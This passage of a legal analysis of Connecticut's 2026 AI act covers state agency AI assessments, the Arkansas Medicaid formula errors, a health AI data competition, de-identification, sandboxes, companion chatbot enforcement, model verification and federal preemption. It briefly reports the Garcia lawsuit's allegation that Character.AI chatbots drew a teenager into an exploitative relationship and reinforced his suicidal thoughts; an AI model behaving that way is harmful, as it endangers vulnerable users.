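| What the phrase qualifies | Cybersecurity tools | Data analytics tools | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | Exempt if AI is incidental and not determinative | Same | Same |
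| Only "system" | Always exempt | Always exempt | Exempt if AI is incidental and not determinative |
| "Data analytics tool or system" | Always exempt | Exempt if AI is incidental and not determinative | Not exempt |

The middle row's reading would defeat much of the section's purpose. Software that predicts which patients will deteriorate or which Medicaid requests lack support is a kind of data analytics, so an agency could avoid the rules by describing it that way. The Office of Legislative Research's paraphrase adds an "or" after "cybersecurity tool", which fits the bottom row best. The top and bottom rows give the same result for most health AI, but a medical records system whose only AI is a spelling checker, for example, would be exempt under the top row and perhaps not under the bottom one.

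The exception applies only if the AI is both incidental and not determinative, because the phrase joins the two conditions with "and". An agency therefore can't rely on the exception just because a person makes the final decision. If a tool exists to make AI recommendations, the AI is not incidental to it.

### Three cases

| Tool | Must its use meet state standards? | Must an agency post an assessment? | Will it be in the inventory? |
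|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's tool that ranks Medicaid prior authorization requests | Yes | Only if the state acquires the tool | Unclear |
| Triage model in a state psychiatric hospital | Yes | Yes if the hospital buys it, no if its staff build it | It should be |
| Diagnostic tool at UConn Health | Very likely, though the policy is only advisory for universities | Very likely, if UConn Health buys it | Probably not |

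DSS uses contractors to run parts of Medicaid. Gainwell Technologies, for example, is the program's fiscal agent (Connecticut Department of Social Services, 2026). If a different contractor used AI to rank prior authorization requests and had its nurses review the highest-ranked ones first, a low-ranked request for home oxygen might wait for days, even though the software denied nothing.

The contractor acts for DSS, so it must follow the state's standards, but only a "state agency" that acquires AI must complete and post an assessment under § 38. If the contractor bought the tool and DSS pays for finished reviews, DSS could argue that it acquired a service, not AI. The policy covers contractors, so it would still call for an assessment, but nobody would have to publish it. The tool might also be missing from the inventory, which covers systems "in use by any state agency". DSS could solve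 both problems by requiring disclosure in its contracts.

In the psychiatric hospital case, a model scores new patients' risk of suicide or violence, and staff use the scores to decide whom a psychiatrist sees first. Section 38 uses the definition of a state agency in § 1-79 of the general statutes, which includes any "institution" in the executive branch, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's compilation. The hospital therefore has to comply. The exception doesn't apply, because producing AI risk scores is the model's whole purpose.

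If the hospital buys the model, the public can read the assessment 60 days before staff start using the model. But only the 2023 law's assessment requirement clearly applies to a model built by the hospital's own data team, and that assessment can stay private. This is odd because an in-house model may need more scrutiny than one that other hospitals have already tried.

**UConn Health.** Section 1-79 also includes each "constituent unit of the state system of higher education". Another statute, which PocketLaw reproduces, names the University of Connecticut as one, and the Connecticut Office of the State Comptroller lists the UConn Health Center as an agency. A UConn Health tool that checks scans for cancer is therefore very likely subject to § 38. Coverage would be less certain for a hospital that UConn Health ran through a separate corporation, because the definition does not mention subsidiaries.

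The bigger difficulty is that the policy only "encouraged" public universities to adopt it. UConn Health could argue that it already complies because the policy requires nothing of it. But the legislature chose a definition that expressly includes universities, which would have little effect if universities could ignore the standards. The better reading is that § 38 binds UConn Health to the policy, including its ban on entering health information into language models. OPM could remove the doubt by revising the policy's scope.

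The inventory uses a narrower definition, in Justia's *2019 Connecticut General Statutes* (2019), that covers only the executive branch. The AI policy uses the same definition and treats universities as outside it, so the inventory will probably not include UConn Health's tools.

Section 38 covers Connecticut's health insurance exchange only in part. The exchange is a quasi-public agency, a category that § 1-79 defines separately from state agencies. It probably has to follow the state's standards when it handles Medicaid applications for DSS, but not when it helps people buy private insurance.

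### What an impact assessment could have caught in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would get. Nurses had previously used their own judgment. Under the new system, they asked each person a long list of questions, and software used the answers to assign the person to a group with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32, although her condition had not improved, as Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018).

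A lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas exposed two errors. The software vendor had used a version of the formula that ignored problems related to diabetes, and the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. According to Lecher, the cerebral palsy error produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours. In May 2018, a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula because the state had adopted it without proper public notice.

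An impact assessment could have caught the cerebral palsy error if Arkansas had run the finished software on a few hundred current recipients and compared the results with the nurses' decisions. A sharp drop for everyone with one diagnosis would have been easy to see. Connecticut's assessors would have reason to look for such a pattern because the 2023 law covers disability discrimination. But the policy does not require this test, and an assessment based only on the vendor's description would probably have missed the error. If a software update introduced the error after deployment, the agency might not notice until the next yearly assessment.

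Other problems came from how people used the system. Lecher describes an assessor who recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated. A trial in which several assessors evaluate the same patients might reveal such errors, but a study of the software alone would not.

Some cuts may not have been errors, because a formula that divides a limited amount of care will give some people fewer hours than a sympathetic nurse would, even when it works as designed. An assessment can reveal that choice before it takes effect, and 60 days gives advocates some time to object, but neither § 38 nor the policy sets a minimum level of care or requires the agency to respond to objections.

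Section 38 also might not cover a formula like Arkansas's, because the section does not define artificial intelligence. Section 37's definition includes techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", and a formula that replaces a nurse's judgment arguably qualifies. But Connecticut's procedure for identifying AI lists eight signs, including adapting to new information and giving different outputs for the same input. A fixed formula does neither, so an agency that followed the procedure could easily conclude that the formula was not AI.

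The same doubt applies to simpler software that Connecticut uses now. A July 2026 opinion piece in CT Mirror describes how DSS's automated eligibility system may record a failed document upload as a missing document and move the case toward closure. Software can do this without AI, and if the DSS system does, § 38 would not apply, even if many people lost their benefits.

In Arkansas, the errors were discovered because people challenged cuts to their own care. Connecticut's Medicaid members can also request a hearing when the state denies or reduces their care, and federal rules entitle them to a written notice with reasons. But § 38 does not require that notice to mention AI, so a member may not know that a posted assessment relates to the decision.

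## State programs for testing and developing health AI

Public Act 26-15 also includes measures to encourage new health AI, but they commit the state to very little. The comptroller may help with a competition and supply data for it, and officials and experts will study a regulatory sandbox and a research network of health care providers. None of these measures funds health AI products or relaxes any rules for them.

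### The health AI competition

Section 32 allows the state comptroller to join the steering committee of a competition on using AI to improve health outcomes and health equity, but only during the fiscal year ending June 30, 2027. The comptroller would work with Connecticut Innovations, the state's venture capital organization, and with "a center for health care innovation at a health system in the state". The comptroller may also give competitors data for building models that improve patients' outcomes and reduce costs.

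The act does not create the competition or name its organizer. The most likely organizer is Yale New Haven Health, whose Center for Health Care Innovation held a similar contest, the Health AI Championship, in May 2025. Yale New Haven Health (2025) credits Senator Maroney and the state, among others, with supporting that contest. It drew 54 applications, and six winning teams shared $275,000. First prize went to a model that predicts how soon a potential organ donor will die after doctors remove the breathing tube. Its predictions could spare transplant teams wasted trips.

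As of early December 2026, five months into the fiscal year, neither the comptroller nor Yale New Haven Health appears to have announced a competition under § 32 or a release of data. The center held an awards contest on May 27, the day the governor signed the act, but that was in the previous fiscal year. Yale New Haven Health's *Health AI Symposium Event Summary* (2026), which covers the awards, does not mention the comptroller or state data.

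Garfunkel Wild's alert describes § 32 as creating "structured opportunities" for health systems and AI developers. This overstates the section, because the comptroller can decline to take part. The 2025 contest was also open only to employees and faculty of Connecticut hospitals and health systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Yale New Haven is hosting an AI competition*. But § 32 does not restrict who may enter, so an outside AI company could get the data if the organizers let it compete.

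The act does not specify which data the comptroller may share. One plausible source is the health plans for state employees and other public workers, which have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*). Claims from these plans would include diagnoses, procedures and payments, but not the heart tracings or doctors' notes that several of the 2025 winners analyzed. They would also leave out people who are uninsured or on Medicaid, a serious gap for a competition about health equity.

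Data and prize money help mainly with building a model. Section 32 offers no help with getting an approved model into daily use, which may be harder. Richa Sharma, whose stroke tool won a second prize in 2025, told the center's 2026 symposium that this step is "a completely different challenge".

### What competitors must promise

Before receiving any data, a competitor must sign an agreement with the comptroller promising not to sell, transfer or license the data or try to reidentify them. The competitor must also use the data "exclusively for the purposes of such competition and as expressly authorized" by the comptroller.

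These are minimum terms, and the comptroller would be wise to add more. The act does not require competitors to delete the data afterward, meet a security standard or pay a penalty for a breach. Patients would not be parties to the agreement, so they would probably have to rely on the comptroller to enforce it.

The act also does not make clear whether a competitor may sell a model it trained on the data. The competitor could argue that the ban on sales covers only the data, and that a competition meant to improve care would be pointless if nobody could use the winning models. The comptroller could reply that selling the model exploits the data for a purpose beyond the competition. Models can also memorize parts of their training data, so selling one might disclose patients' records. The agreement should settle whether competitors may sell their models before work starts.

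### The committee version's larger program

The committee version would have required the state to run a permanent program. The table compares it with § 32.

| | Committee version | Act |
|---|---|---|
| State's role | Office of Health Strategy must create a program by July 1, 2026 | Comptroller may join a steering committee |
| Data | Private health data from the statewide health information exchange | "Relevant data", which the act does not define |
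| Privacy terms | Removal of all personally identifying information | Compliance with HIPAA, other laws and de-identification standards, plus a signed agreement |
| Competition | At least yearly, open to the public, with a report on the results | One fiscal year, with no report required |

The Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) on the committee version estimated that the program in that version would cost $2 million a year, including $1.5 million for a vendor to handle the technical and legal work of de-identifying and releasing clinical data. The office's *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) of April 22 on the amended bill lists only a "potential cost" for providing data and protecting privacy, with no figure. The comptroller has to cover any such cost from available funds, which is a reason to expect a small release of data or none.

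The act's privacy terms are stronger than those in the committee version, which did not require researchers to sign anything despite the Connecticut Hospital Association's warning about reidentification. Under the act, a competitor who reidentified patients would be breaking a written promise.

### How de-identification works

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify health data, and § 32 does not choose between them.

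Under the Safe Harbor method, an organization removes 18 types of identifiers, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and exact dates. It may keep the year of an event, ages up to 89 and, in most areas, the first three digits of a ZIP code. It also must not actually know that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

Under the **Expert Determination** method, a person with suitable statistical expertise analyzes the data, concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents the reasons. This method is more flexible than Safe Harbor. For example, a model that predicts winter surges in emergency rooms needs the month of each visit, which Safe Harbor requires removing but an expert might allow.

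Ordinary facts in a health record can together identify a patient even after names are removed. Suppose a record describes a 47-year-old with a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, living in a ZIP code with 8,000 residents. If one in 80 residents is 47, about 100 people there are that age. On average, 0.01 of them would have the disease, so the patient is almost certainly the only match. A neighbor who knows about the disease could find the record and learn everything else in it, such as treatment for depression.

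The next table shows what happens when the record is less precise, assuming that the three-digit ZIP area has 400,000 residents and the disease is equally common at every age and in every place.

| Location and age in the record | People who match | Expected number of others with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Full ZIP code, age 47 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Three-digit ZIP code, age 47 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Three-digit ZIP code, age 40 to 49 | 50,000 | 5 |

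Safe Harbor generally permits the combination in the second row, but there is still about a 60% chance that nobody else in the area matches the record. An expert might require the third row's age range or remove rare diseases altogether. Either change protects patients but makes the data less useful, especially for research on rare diseases.

Once data meet either standard, HIPAA no longer restricts their use. The competitor's signed agreement then becomes the main protection for patients.

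### Open data for AI

Section 36, a separate provision on open data, takes effect on July 1, 2027, and includes no such agreement. It gives the state's Chief Data Officer until January 1, 2028, to review the valuable data that executive agencies hold. The officer must then identify and publish data that could be useful for AI and support economic development.

Agencies must follow privacy law and determine which data they need to combine or remove before publishing. They also need policies to ensure that the data are good quality and do not lead to unlawful discrimination. These requirements are sensible, but anyone can download open data without promising not to identify the people in them, and the state can't recall the copies. For health data, it would be much safer to publish totals, such as each town's yearly emergency visits for asthma, than individual records.

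### The sandbox plan

Section 3 requires the Commissioner of Economic and Community Development to plan a regulatory sandbox in consultation with four other commissioners, including those for public health and insurance. Recommendations for legislation are due by January 1, 2028. Lawmakers would then have to pass another act before any company could test a product under lighter rules.

The plan's stated purpose is "a competitive business environment" for AI. Section 3 does not mention patient safety or require the sandbox to produce evidence about the products it admits. In an interview titled *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI said that the industry's biggest obstacle was proving that its tools work, rather than policy. A sandbox can provide such proof only if companies have to measure and disclose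 their results.

The commissioner must also contact sandbox programs in other states about a reciprocal arrangement. A broad arrangement could let a company admitted to another state's program test its product in Connecticut too. Connecticut would then be relying on the other state's judgment about safety, so it matters how those states run their programs.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has used a sandbox for health AI. In 2024 the state set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that temporarily relax state rules for a company. The first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. A similar agreement in Connecticut could suspend some of the conditions in § 6 of the act, if the legislature allowed it.

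In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions. The system checks that the patient is in Utah, looks up their prescriptions and asks questions like those a doctor would ask. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs but excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the AI can renew drugs in that class on its own. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system.

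The main evidence at the launch was Doctronic's own report that its AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This match rate is high, but treating a new sore throat is different from deciding whether a patient should stay on a heart drug. The 250 reviewed renewals are more relevant but few. Even if doctors found no errors in them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

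The American Medical Association objected that using AI in this way without a doctor's input poses serious risks to patients. Some renewals do require more than the patient's answers. A patient taking spironolactone, for example, may feel well while their potassium rises to a dangerous level, so a safe renewal also depends on a recent blood test. Supporters can reply that patients are also harmed when they run out of medication because they can't get an appointment. The pilot should therefore compare its patients with similar patients in the ordinary system, and count both missed doses and bad renewals.

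Connecticut could follow Utah in gradually reducing doctors' review, but with larger samples for riskier drugs and a requirement to publish errors. It could waive only its own rules, such as those on who may prescribe, so companies would still have to comply with federal law, including any FDA rules that apply to their software.

### A research collaborative among providers

Section 16 concerns an earlier stage of development, when researchers need enough patients to build and test a model. Legislative leaders may ask the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering to appoint fellows, who would study several AI topics without pay from the state. One topic is the benefits of a statewide research collaborative of health care providers that would develop AI and train workers while protecting patients' privacy. The fellows' joint report is due by January 1, 2027, but there will be no report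 if no leader requests a fellow.

A collaborative would help most with uncommon conditions. If each of ten hospitals treats 30 patients a year with a disease, none has enough to test a model properly, but together they have 300. The hospitals could train a model without pooling their records by using federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and shares only the changes to the model, which a coordinator combines. This reduces the privacy risk, but the changes can still sometimes reveal information about the patients.

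The act calls for the fellows to evaluate the collaborative's benefits but does not mention its costs. A useful report would have to cover both, including who would pay smaller hospitals to put their records into a common format. The report goes to the legislature's commerce and consumer protection committees, not to its public health committee.

### The working group

The § 18 working group could propose broader rules for health AI in its report, due by February 1, 2027. None of its 16 voting seats is reserved for health care, but six are for representatives of the AI industry, related industries or businesses that use AI.

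Someone from health care could still get a seat. A hospital executive might represent the industries that use AI, and the act does not specify an occupation for the two members chosen by the consumer protection committee's leaders. The 13 nonvoting members include the comptroller and the attorney general, but not the public health, insurance or social services commissioners. Unless those who fill the open seats choose someone with clinical experience, the group may have no such member when it reviews laws such as California's rules on AI messages to patients.

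## Enforcement and federal limits on state law

From January 1, 2027, the attorney general can sue the operator of an AI companion for breaking the companion rules, and does not have to warn the operator first. Employers temporarily get a grace period, but companion operators do not. The companion sections also make the attorney general the sole enforcer, which presumably stops the Commissioner of Consumer Protection from using the hearings and cease-and-desist orders that CUTPA normally allows.

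### What a breach can cost

The act sets no penalties of its own for companions, so CUTPA's apply. A court can order an operator to stop a practice, return customers' money and pay the state's attorney's fees. It can also impose penalties of up to $5,000 for each willful violation and up to $25,000 for each violation of an injunction. Under CUTPA, a violation is willful if the operator knew or should have known that its conduct was a violation.

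The size of a penalty depends mostly on how a court counts violations. Suppose a company with 2,000 users in Connecticut runs a companion with no crisis protocol. The company could argue that the missing protocol is a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $5,000. The attorney general could argue that § 5 forbids providing a companion "to a user" without a protocol, so each user is a separate violation and the maximum is $10 million. The attorney general's reading fits the wording better, but no court has ruled on it.

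The committee version would have left the same question open but set higher penalties, which would have increased daily for violations of the protocol and notice rules. It would also have let families sue, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis.

| | Committee version | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the protocol or notice rules | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation | Up to $5,000 for each willful violation |
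| Breach of the rules on minors | Up to $25,000 for each violation | Up to $5,000 for each willful violation |
| Private suits over the rules on minors | Yes, by the minor or a parent, for actual and punitive damages, within three years | Probably not |

For the company in the example, the committee version's maximum penalty would have been $1.5 million if the missing protocol counted as one violation, and $3 billion if each user counted as a separate violation. The act's maximum is far lower either way.

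The act itself makes a breach an unfair or deceptive practice, so a hospital that runs an AI companion probably cannot avoid CUTPA liability by citing *Haynes*, the Connecticut Supreme Court decision that excludes professional negligence from CUTPA.

### Whether minors and their parents can sue

CUTPA normally lets people sue if they lose money or property because of an unfair practice. Section 5 removes that right by making CUTPA's private-suit provision inapplicable and by ruling out reading the section as the basis for a private right of action. Section 6, on minors, has neither clause and provides only that a breach "shall be enforced solely by the Attorney General".

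A parent could argue that the difference is deliberate. The legislature also put both sentences in the sections on AI subscriptions and hiring tools, so it knew how to bar private suits. Minors are also the users it most wanted to protect, and the committee had given them a right to sue. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the amended bill reflects the difference too, since it mentions a bar on private suits only for the protocol, the notices and the ban on claiming to be human.

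An operator would rely on the word "solely", which would have almost no effect if parents could enforce § 6. Section 39, on social media, makes a breach an unfair practice without naming a sole enforcer, which suggests the legislature left out "solely" when it wanted to keep private suits possible. The Senate also deleted the express right to sue from the committee's version, and courts are reluctant to restore what a legislature has removed.

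The operator has the better argument because the parent's reading contradicts the plain meaning of the main enforcement clause in § 6. The operator's reading makes the extra sentences in § 5 repetitive, but drafters often repeat themselves out of caution.

The omissions in Section 6 could still help a family indirectly. Connecticut courts sometimes treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury. Section 5 seems to block this argument by stating that it is not "the basis for a private right of action". Section 6 has no such wording, so a parent could bring an ordinary negligence suit and cite the breach as proof of carelessness. The operator would reply that such a suit is still private enforcement of the statute.

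Even if a court allowed CUTPA suits under § 6, a family would have to show a loss of money or property. Subscription fees or therapy bills might qualify, but a teenager's distress would not be enough by itself.

### Malpractice and product liability claims

The act leaves malpractice and product liability law in place. A malpractice claim is strongest when a clinician or hospital chose the chatbot. If a clinic tells patients to report symptoms to a chatbot and nobody reads its alerts, an injured patient can argue that a reasonably prudent clinic would have read them. A malpractice claim is harder to make against a software company that employs no clinicians and never had the plaintiff as a patient.

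Connecticut's Product Liability Act is the more natural basis for a suit against the company. It makes sellers responsible for harm from defective products, including those with unsafe designs or inadequate warnings, and the plaintiff does not always have to prove carelessness. But the statute dates from 1979 and does not settle whether a chatbot is a product.

The best-known case on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful death suit over a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, a platform of chatbot characters. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the 2024 suit alleged that the chatbots drew the child into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to continue insofar as they concerned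 the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed.

That distinction matters for health chatbots. A patient who complains that the product had no way of recognizing an emergency is challenging its design, and may have an easier case than a patient who complains about a single piece of bad advice, which is closer to challenging what the product said. The Florida ruling does not bind Connecticut courts.

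State lawsuits may help private plaintiffs as well. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and Calvert (2026) expects in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that plaintiffs will use the case as a model whether or not the state wins. But even plaintiffs with strong claims will recover little if the company cannot pay. Character.AI's owner is now in bankruptcy, where people with injury claims generally have to compete with its other creditors.

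### Outside verification of AI models

Section 33 creates a pilot program in which independent bodies check AI models against safety standards. The program runs from July 1, 2027, to June 30, 2030. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five of these bodies, and AI companies can choose whether to seek verification.

A prospective verifier must name the risks it will check, propose an acceptable level for each, and explain how it will measure them. For a health chatbot, one risk might be failing to recognize emergencies, measured by the share of test cases in which the chatbot sends the user to a hospital. The act does not specify that share. The department's agreement with each verifier sets minimum standards, so the pilot's value will depend heavily on whether the department's staff can tell a demanding test from an easy one.

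Companies may want verification because they can use it as evidence in private lawsuits for personal injury or property damage, but only if the harm falls within the verification's approved scope. Verification has no effect in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency.

Suppose a verifier has approved a health companion for recognizing emergencies. A user describes a fever and a stiff neck, the companion recommends rest, and the user turns out to have meningitis.

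| Case | Can the company cite its verification? |
|---|---|
| The user sues over the missed meningitis | Yes, but the jury decides how much it is worth |
| Another user sues because the companion encouraged self-harm | No, because this harm is outside the approved scope |
| The attorney general sues because the companion has no crisis protocol | No |
| The user sues, and the company had hidden failed tests from the verifier | Presumably not |

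The last answer is uncertain only because the act is carelessly drafted. The act says the whole evidence rule does not apply if a company was reckless, misled its verifier or ignored a required correction. Read literally, that would also lift the ban on using verification against the state, which would reward the worst companies. The legislature must have meant that such companies lose the rule's benefit.

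The user in the first case has good replies to the company's evidence. Verification applies to an AI model, but patients use a product built on it. Cantor and colleagues found that the same models could respond very differently to questions about suicide depending on whether researchers used a public chatbot or the API. The act partly addresses this problem by requiring verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment context. If the company changed the model in March and the user fell ill in April, the user's lawyer should ask whether anyone had tested the new version.

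The committee version would have protected companies more than the pilot does. Its safe harbor program offered companies that followed approved guidelines some protection from CUTPA and the state privacy law, plus a chance to correct breaches. The pilot is better for patients because verification does not shield anyone from state enforcement and can still be rejected by a jury.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts, when few injury suits will have reached a jury. The act also does not settle whether a company can still use its verification in a trial held after June 2030.

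### The attorney general's guidance and Character.AI

Attorney General Tong published a short summary of the act's requirements on September 16, 2026. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) lists duties such as offering parental controls and preventing chatbots from encouraging disordered eating. The parental controls duty comes from § 6, which requires operators to give minors and parents tools for managing screen time and account settings.

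The summary could mislead health companies. It opens with a start date of October 1, 2026, but the companion rules start three months later. It also describes the crisis protocol as a duty of companies that offer chatbots to children, although § 5 protects adults too. It omits the health exclusions and the conditions for offering mental health services, so operators have no official guidance on what counts as "industry standards" or "clinical best practices".

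Tong's office may need technical help to answer such questions. Section 35 requires it to set up a technology fellowship pilot with a nonprofit, but only within available appropriations.

Character.AI's bankruptcy offers the clearest sign of how Tong might use the companion rules. The company planned to auction its platform on December 1, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of those chats were with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Tong and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed sale, according to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*. They argued that the service already appears to violate unfair practices laws and would also violate new chatbot laws, including Connecticut's, from January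 1.

A buyer that kept the service running in Connecticut would become an operator on that date. Character.AI has voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but the Illinois Attorney General warns that a buyer could lift those restrictions. Section 6 would still require the buyer to take measures to stop a "therapist" character from offering mental health services to known minors, because a platform of fictional characters is not "designed to deliver mental health services".

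Attorneys general can also act without companion laws. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, under their ordinary laws on unfair and deceptive practices. Tong could use CUTPA the same way if a court or Congress blocked the companion rules, but he would have to prove the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

### The executive order and its exception for child safety

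President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Under the order, some states could also lose federal broadband money. The order also called for a legislative proposal that would override state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Connecticut's act remains enforceable unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

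Under the order, the legislative proposal must not seek to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on the state's own purchase and use of AI. The first exception should cover most of § 6, and the second should cover §§ 37 and 38. The crisis protocol and notices for adults in § 5 do not fit either exception.

But these exceptions restrict only what the administration may propose to Congress and do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. The Justice Department has already opposed a state law on harmful AI products. In August 2026, it filed a statement supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

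Connecticut's companion rules are a less obvious target than some other laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though Colorado had already repealed it. Connecticut dropped its own version of that rule in 2025. The order has not deterred states in general, which were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

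### Bills in Congress

Congress could do what the order cannot. Three proposals from 2026 would affect the companion rules differently.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The companion rules would probably survive, because they regulate a product offered to the public. A company might object that it cannot prevent harmful answers without retraining its model. Connecticut could reply that filters, instructions and a separate crisis detector can prevent many such answers without changing the model.

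The same month, the White House offered to support federal online safety measures, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). This could be a poor trade for health care, because age checks would not help a suicidal adult who now benefits from § 5.

A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on Connecticut would depend on how it defined a state AI law. A broad definition could override the companion rules but leave CUTPA and malpractice law in place, since those apply to everyone. The duty of care could protect patients better than § 5 if injured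 people could enforce it, but worse if only a federal agency could.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's main risks before the midterm elections. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible. Connecticut operators should therefore plan to comply on January 1.

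### Free speech challenges

No company or trade group appears to have sued over a state companion chatbot law. The nearest cases concern social media. On November 13, 2026, the trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law that requires platforms to show mental health warnings, arguing that the state cannot force websites to deliver its message (Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*). A court has blocked a similar Colorado measure, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

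Section 39 of Connecticut's act requires the same kind of warning, so it is more likely than the companion rules to be challenged first. From 2028, platforms must cover at least three-quarters of a young user's screen for 30 seconds with a statement that social media is associated with "significant mental health harms". Companies can dispute that statement far more easily than a notice that a chatbot is AI, and the US Supreme Court has long given states more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a company's own product.

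The referral to 988 is slightly more open to a First Amendment challenge. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state services, including abortion. An operator might argue that § 5 likewise forces it to promote another party's service. But the Court stressed that California's notice had nothing to do with the services the clinics provided, whereas a companion gives the 988 referral in response to what the user has just told it.

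The limits on what AI companions may tell minors are the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. A ban on "excessively praising" a user depends on the content of the words, and it is unclear when praise becomes excessive. *NIFLA* makes it harder for Connecticut to defend the limits on mental health services as ordinary professional regulation, because the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

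The state would first argue that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to call it speech early in the case but did not rule out doing so later. Connecticut could also argue that § 6 targets techniques designed to keep children using a product, and that protecting children justifies some limits. Courts disagree about how far such limits can go. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for Ohio upheld that state's restrictions on minors' use of social media, a decision Techdirt criticized as a "moral panic".

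Neither the Ohio ruling nor the Colorado one binds courts in Connecticut. The New York case could matter more, because New York and Connecticut are both in the Second Circuit. If that appeals court rules on New York's warnings, federal judges in Connecticut will have to follow its reasoning in a challenge to § 39, and perhaps in a challenge to the companion notices. If a court struck down one clause, the rest of the act would probably remain in effect, since Connecticut law presumes that the valid parts of a statute still apply.
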